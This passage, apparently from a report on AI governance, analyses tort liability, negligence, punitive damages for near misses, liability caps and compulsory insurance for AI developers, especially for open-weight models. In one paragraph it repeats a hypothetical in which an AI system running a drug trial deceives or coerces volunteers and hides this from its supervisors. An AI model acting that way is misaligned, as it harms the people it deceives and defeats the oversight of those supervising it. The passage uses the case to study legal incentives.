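Under strict liability, the developer pays for both its precautions and any harm, so it has a reason to minimise the sum of the two. The court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, the court must also work out how much care was enough, and a developer that took that much care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore has too little reason to limit how often it does something risky. A driver might drive too many miles, for example, and a developer might publish too many capable models, even if it tests each one carefully.

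Gabriel Weil, a law professor, goes furthest in relying on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers create risks that other people bear, and that making developers pay corrects this directly. He thinks regulation is good at enforcing established safety practices, but strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for better ones. That incentive is useful for open weights, because no established practice makes refusals survive determined retraining.

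Liability can also apply to every layer at once. In a single case, a court can consider what the developer left in the training data, why the host let customers opt out of its filter, and why the deployer had no filter.

### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it in full, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident, but governments should directly restrict activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

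Liability mostly has an advantage over regulation here, because the parties involved know things a regulator does not. The developer knows what it trained the model on, the modifier knows which safeguards he removed, and the deployer knows its customers. A host that runs the model can see how people use it, but only the user knows what he plans to do with an answer. A regulator would have to ask all of them. However, a developer that never tested a copy of its model with the safeguards removed may know less about the danger than a government institute that did.

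The ability to pay varies much more. Amazon or Microsoft could pay a very large award as a host, but a start-up that deploys a model could not, and most individual modifiers and users have few assets. Shavell notes in a 2005 survey that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money for damages to matter, so criminal law may do more than liability to restrain users. The largest developers could pay for many kinds of harm, but not for a catastrophe. Weil points out in Noema magazine that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to avoid an even bigger one.

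The deployer and the large host are also the easiest to sue, because they do business under their own names. Victims can usually identify the developer too, but they have to link the harm to its weights, and the developer may be in another country. Modifiers and users of private copies are the hardest to find.

A liability system costs little to administer until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check every developer whether or not its models cause harm. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell's later encyclopedia entry, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. A case against a deployer may need little evidence beyond the deployer's logs, but adding the developer and the modifier would mean paying experts to reconstruct what each did to the weights. Many victims would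 never sue. If a scammer used a stripped model to take $500 from each of 10,000 people, the total loss would be $5 million, but no single victim would have much reason to hire a lawyer.

Liability therefore works best against established deployers and large hosts, and worst against modifiers and users. Whether it works against a developer depends largely on the size of the harm.

### A safeguard that nobody buys

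Suppose a developer is about to publish a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that chance. The expected harm is 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million without the safeguard and $25 million with it. The safeguard would prevent $25 million of expected harm for $20 million, so leaving it out would be negligent under the cost-benefit test in the previous section.

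But the developer has only $1 billion in assets and can't lose more than that. Its expected damages fall from $1 million to $0.5 million, so the safeguard saves it $0.5 million. If victims could trace only one such harm in five to the developer, it would save $0.1 million. Under strict liability, the saving is:

S = (p₀ − p₁) × q × D

p₀ is the probability of the harm without the safeguard, p₁ is the probability with it, q is the chance that victims trace the harm to the developer, and D is the harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller.

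| Who decides | What the safeguard saves them | Is it worth $20 million to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $25 million | Yes |
| Developer with $1 billion, always traced | $0.5 million | No |
| Developer with $1 billion, traced one time in five | $0.1 million | No |
| Developer with at least $50 billion, always traced | $25 million | Yes |
| Developer with at least $50 billion, traced one time in five | $5 million | No |

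Even a developer that could pay for the whole disaster would buy the safeguard only if it expected victims to trace the harm to it at least four times in five. Economists usually recommend higher damages when harm is hard to trace. In his 2008 entry, Shavell explains that if a defendant pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, damages should be 1/q times the harm. Here that would be $250 billion, which the developer would be even less likely to have.

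In this example, negligence gives developers somewhat more reason to buy the safeguard than strict liability does, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. Buying the safeguard would save a developer with $1 billion in assets its full $1 million in expected damages. A developer that expected victims to trace every harm would need $20 billion in assets before the safeguard was worth buying, compared with $40 billion under strict liability. This assumes that courts would accept the safeguard as the right level of care, which they may not for a new technology.

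A tax equal to the expected harm would work even for the poorer developer. That developer would owe $50 million without the safeguard and $25 million with it, and could afford either. Shavell recommends such taxes when the possible harm far exceeds the assets of whoever might cause it. But the government would need to know the 0.1% before release, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI model that precisely. Weil rejects an AI tax for a similar reason.

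### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for disasters that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, and each suffers $100,000 in damage, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

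Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost was $2 billion. Weil would have the court add that amount as punitive damages (damages beyond compensation), so each participant would receive another $20 million. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or stop the courts from functioning.

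In the $50 billion example, this method gives an award of $50 million after a near miss, or $25 million if the developer had bought the safeguard. The $1 billion developer could afford either. If a near miss were certain, the safeguard would save the developer $25 million and be worth buying. If only one such risk in ten led to a near miss, the expected saving would drop to $2.5 million, unless courts multiplied the award by ten.

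Weil admits that American law is an obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to one. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen, and a tenfold error would turn a $2 billion award into $20 billion or $200 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least has evidence of how one system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

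Some catastrophic risks may never produce a small accident first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also concedes that companies might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large risk. He would base the award partly on how closely the small accidents are connected to the large risk, so that preventing only the accidents saves a company less money.

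With open weights, outsiders may never learn of a near miss on a private machine, and if they do, the developer can blame whoever modified the model.

### Strict liability and shared liability

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends it for some AI harms but would loosen the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. But strict liability doesn't make defendants richer or easier to find, so the $1 billion developer would have the same poor incentive.

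It can also work badly when several companies contribute to the same harm. Suppose a court would split $50 billion in damages equally between a developer and a host, and each could pay its share. Either could buy the safeguard for $20 million, but that would reduce its own expected liability by only $12.5 million, so neither will buy it unless they agree to share the cost. Shavell's 2005 survey favours negligence in this situation, because a company can then owe the whole amount if it is the only one that failed to take care. A developer and a large host could share the cost through a contract, but neither can make a contract with an unknown modifier.

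Joint liability along the chain lets the victim collect full damages from whichever company can pay. This helps when whoever modified the model has disappeared, and it gives richer companies a reason to supervise poorer ones. Shavell calls companies in this position gatekeepers. An architect who would be liable for a hotel's collapse can keep it from opening by refusing to certify it as safe. Similarly, a liable cloud company could refuse to run a model until it saw the results of a worst-case test.

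The disadvantage is that more companies end up in court, and all of them spend time working out what they might owe. Shavell's example is a homeowner held liable for an accident caused by a truck on its way to deliver something to him, which would add legal costs but hardly any safety. A repository with two million models would be in a similar position with most of them, and would probably delete obscure models instead of inspecting them. Buytaert's principle of matching responsibility to control would avoid some of these problems, but would leave some victims with nobody who can pay them.

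### Limits on liability for certified developers

Another proposal, from Kierans and colleagues, would reward careful AI developers by limiting their liability. They take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. They want a federal body to certify developers that properly document their risks and safety decisions, and they think a cap would encourage developers to seek certification voluntarily. They acknowledge that the nuclear cap limits how much victims can collect but does not limit the harm.

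Weil opposes a cap for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to do this for an AI system of any ability, so companies should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. In the invented example, a certificate that capped the developer's liability at $500 million would halve the amount the safeguard saves it, to $0.25 million, weakening its financial reason to use the safeguard.

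Certification could still be worthwhile if the certifier required the safeguard. But then the requirement would be what secured the safeguard, and the liability cap would only be an incentive for developers to accept it. The certifier would also have to choose the requirement carefully. If refusals that anyone can remove were enough for a certificate, a developer could gain lasting legal protection even if the safeguard was removed within an afternoon.

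### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as models become more dangerous. A company couldn't deploy a model unless it convinced an insurer to cover it or its investors to put up enough money instead. Developers would therefore pay for the risk from the start, and people enthusiastic about their own product would no longer be the only ones deciding whether to deploy it.

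Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium in the $50 billion example would be $50 million without the safeguard and $25 million with it. The developer would save $25 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the safeguard, even though it has only $1 billion in assets. It would probably not buy this much cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would go toward damages it could not afford to pay.

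The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions the developer has taken and how much they reduce risk. Shavell warns in his 2005 survey that if insurers can't observe how careful companies are, compulsory insurance can make them less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, with lower premiums for companies that follow specific safety practices. But it notes that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures reduce risk most.

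In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that insurers could reduce the danger from frontier AI, but only if governments design the insurance requirement carefully. He would have a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers), cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. He would bar companies from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market, though he states that it didn't fund the research. He acknowledges that insurers elsewhere have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

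Open weights would be harder to insure than a hosted model. An insurer could inspect the developer's tests before release, but afterwards it couldn't see how people changed or used the copies. Declining to renew the policy wouldn't limit the insurer's exposure if the developer was still liable for harm caused by old copies. People who modify the weights anonymously wouldn't buy insurance.

### What insurers covered in 2026

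The insurance needed for such a requirement doesn't yet exist. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, says Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. That is a thousandth of the harm in the invented example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it.

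Businesses that use AI may lose insurance cover they already have. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a narrower form, CG 40 48, which leaves cover for physical harm in place.

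This choice could determine whether the poisoned neighbour in the previous section is paid. If the deployer's policy included CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay for her injury, and the deployer might have too little money to pay her itself. Under CG 40 48, the policy might still cover her injury. A deployer can therefore become judgment-proof when it renews its insurance, without changing its product.

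It isn't clear how many insurers will use the exclusions. A lawyer said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. AIG has the option but told one regulator that it had no immediate plans to use it. W. R. Berkley proposed much broader wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), written for policyholders, argues that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither include nor exclude it explicitly, which leaves room for disputes over coverage after an accident.

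Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that leading ones now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But they may cap the payout, so that a $5 million policy pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one provider's error. A popular open-weight model could lead to linked claims like these, because thousands of products would share its flaws and the developer couldn't repair them all.

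Insurers that cover AI systems often test them in simulations first, which gives the developer something close to an outside audit. Insurers that exclude AI have no reason to do this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the industry as regulating "by withdrawal", since many businesses won't do what they can't insure. A lack of cover may deter a cautious hospital from using an open-weight model, but it won't deter someone who modifies one anonymously.

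### Would liability stop open publication?

A developer that publishes weights gives away most of the benefit. Suppose a release would be worth $10 million to the developer and $100 million to researchers and businesses, and would cause $50 million in expected harm. Society would gain $60 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $40 million, so it would keep the model closed.

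Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. In principle, this gives developers the right incentives to produce benefits and avoid harm. But a government would have to estimate the value of each release and be willing to pay for it, and developers would be liable even if no subsidy arrived. Courts can also make mistakes, and a careful company that expects unpredictable verdicts may decide not to publish even a fairly safe model.

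Large companies would find liability easier to bear because they can pay awards from their own funds, employ lawyers and spread the cost over paying customers. A small developer that gives its weights away has nobody to charge. Shavell's survey criticises minimum asset requirements because they can exclude companies whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Insurance could help small developers by spreading their risk, but only if they can find a policy they can afford.

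Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai may escape liability if they have no American assets and Chinese courts won't enforce an American judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. Without such a treaty, strict American liability could make American developers withhold their weights while Chinese developers continued to publish. American victims could still sue an American host or deployer that used the Chinese model, which would give those companies, but not people running private copies, a reason to add filters.

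Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, but even he makes an exception for some effects of open weights. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified Llama model to build a biological weapon. But no court would make Meta pay if Chinese laboratories learned from Llama, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model then caused an accident. Weil concludes that some direct regulation of open-source releases may be justified.

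### Liability depends on records

Victims can win only if they can show what happened, and much of the evidence comes from technical controls. Logs can connect a user's question to the model's answer, and signatures can help show whose weights a company ran. The developer's test results can show what it knew before release. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about these tests makes it hard to assign liability for AI. They point to aviation, where software standards require documentation and traceability throughout a program's life.

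In the $50 billion example, better records could make the safeguard worthwhile for a developer able to pay the damages. If logs and provenance records raised the chance of tracing the harm from one in five to nine in ten, the safeguard would save that developer $22.5 million instead of $5 million, which is more than its $20 million cost. The $1 billion developer would still save only $0.45 million.

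But liability can also discourage companies from keeping logs, because victims may use them as evidence against the company. A court can't order disclosure of a conversation that nobody recorded, even under Europe's Product Liability Directive, so legislators might also have to require hosts and deployers to keep logs for a set period. That requirement would create privacy risks for ordinary users and would not cover private copies.

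A logging requirement is a form of regulation, but it would make liability more effective. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using the two together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators know too little about the risk to set perfect rules, and under liability alone, companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. For a dangerous open-weight model, a government could require a worst-case test before release and hold the developer liable for harm from risks that the test missed.
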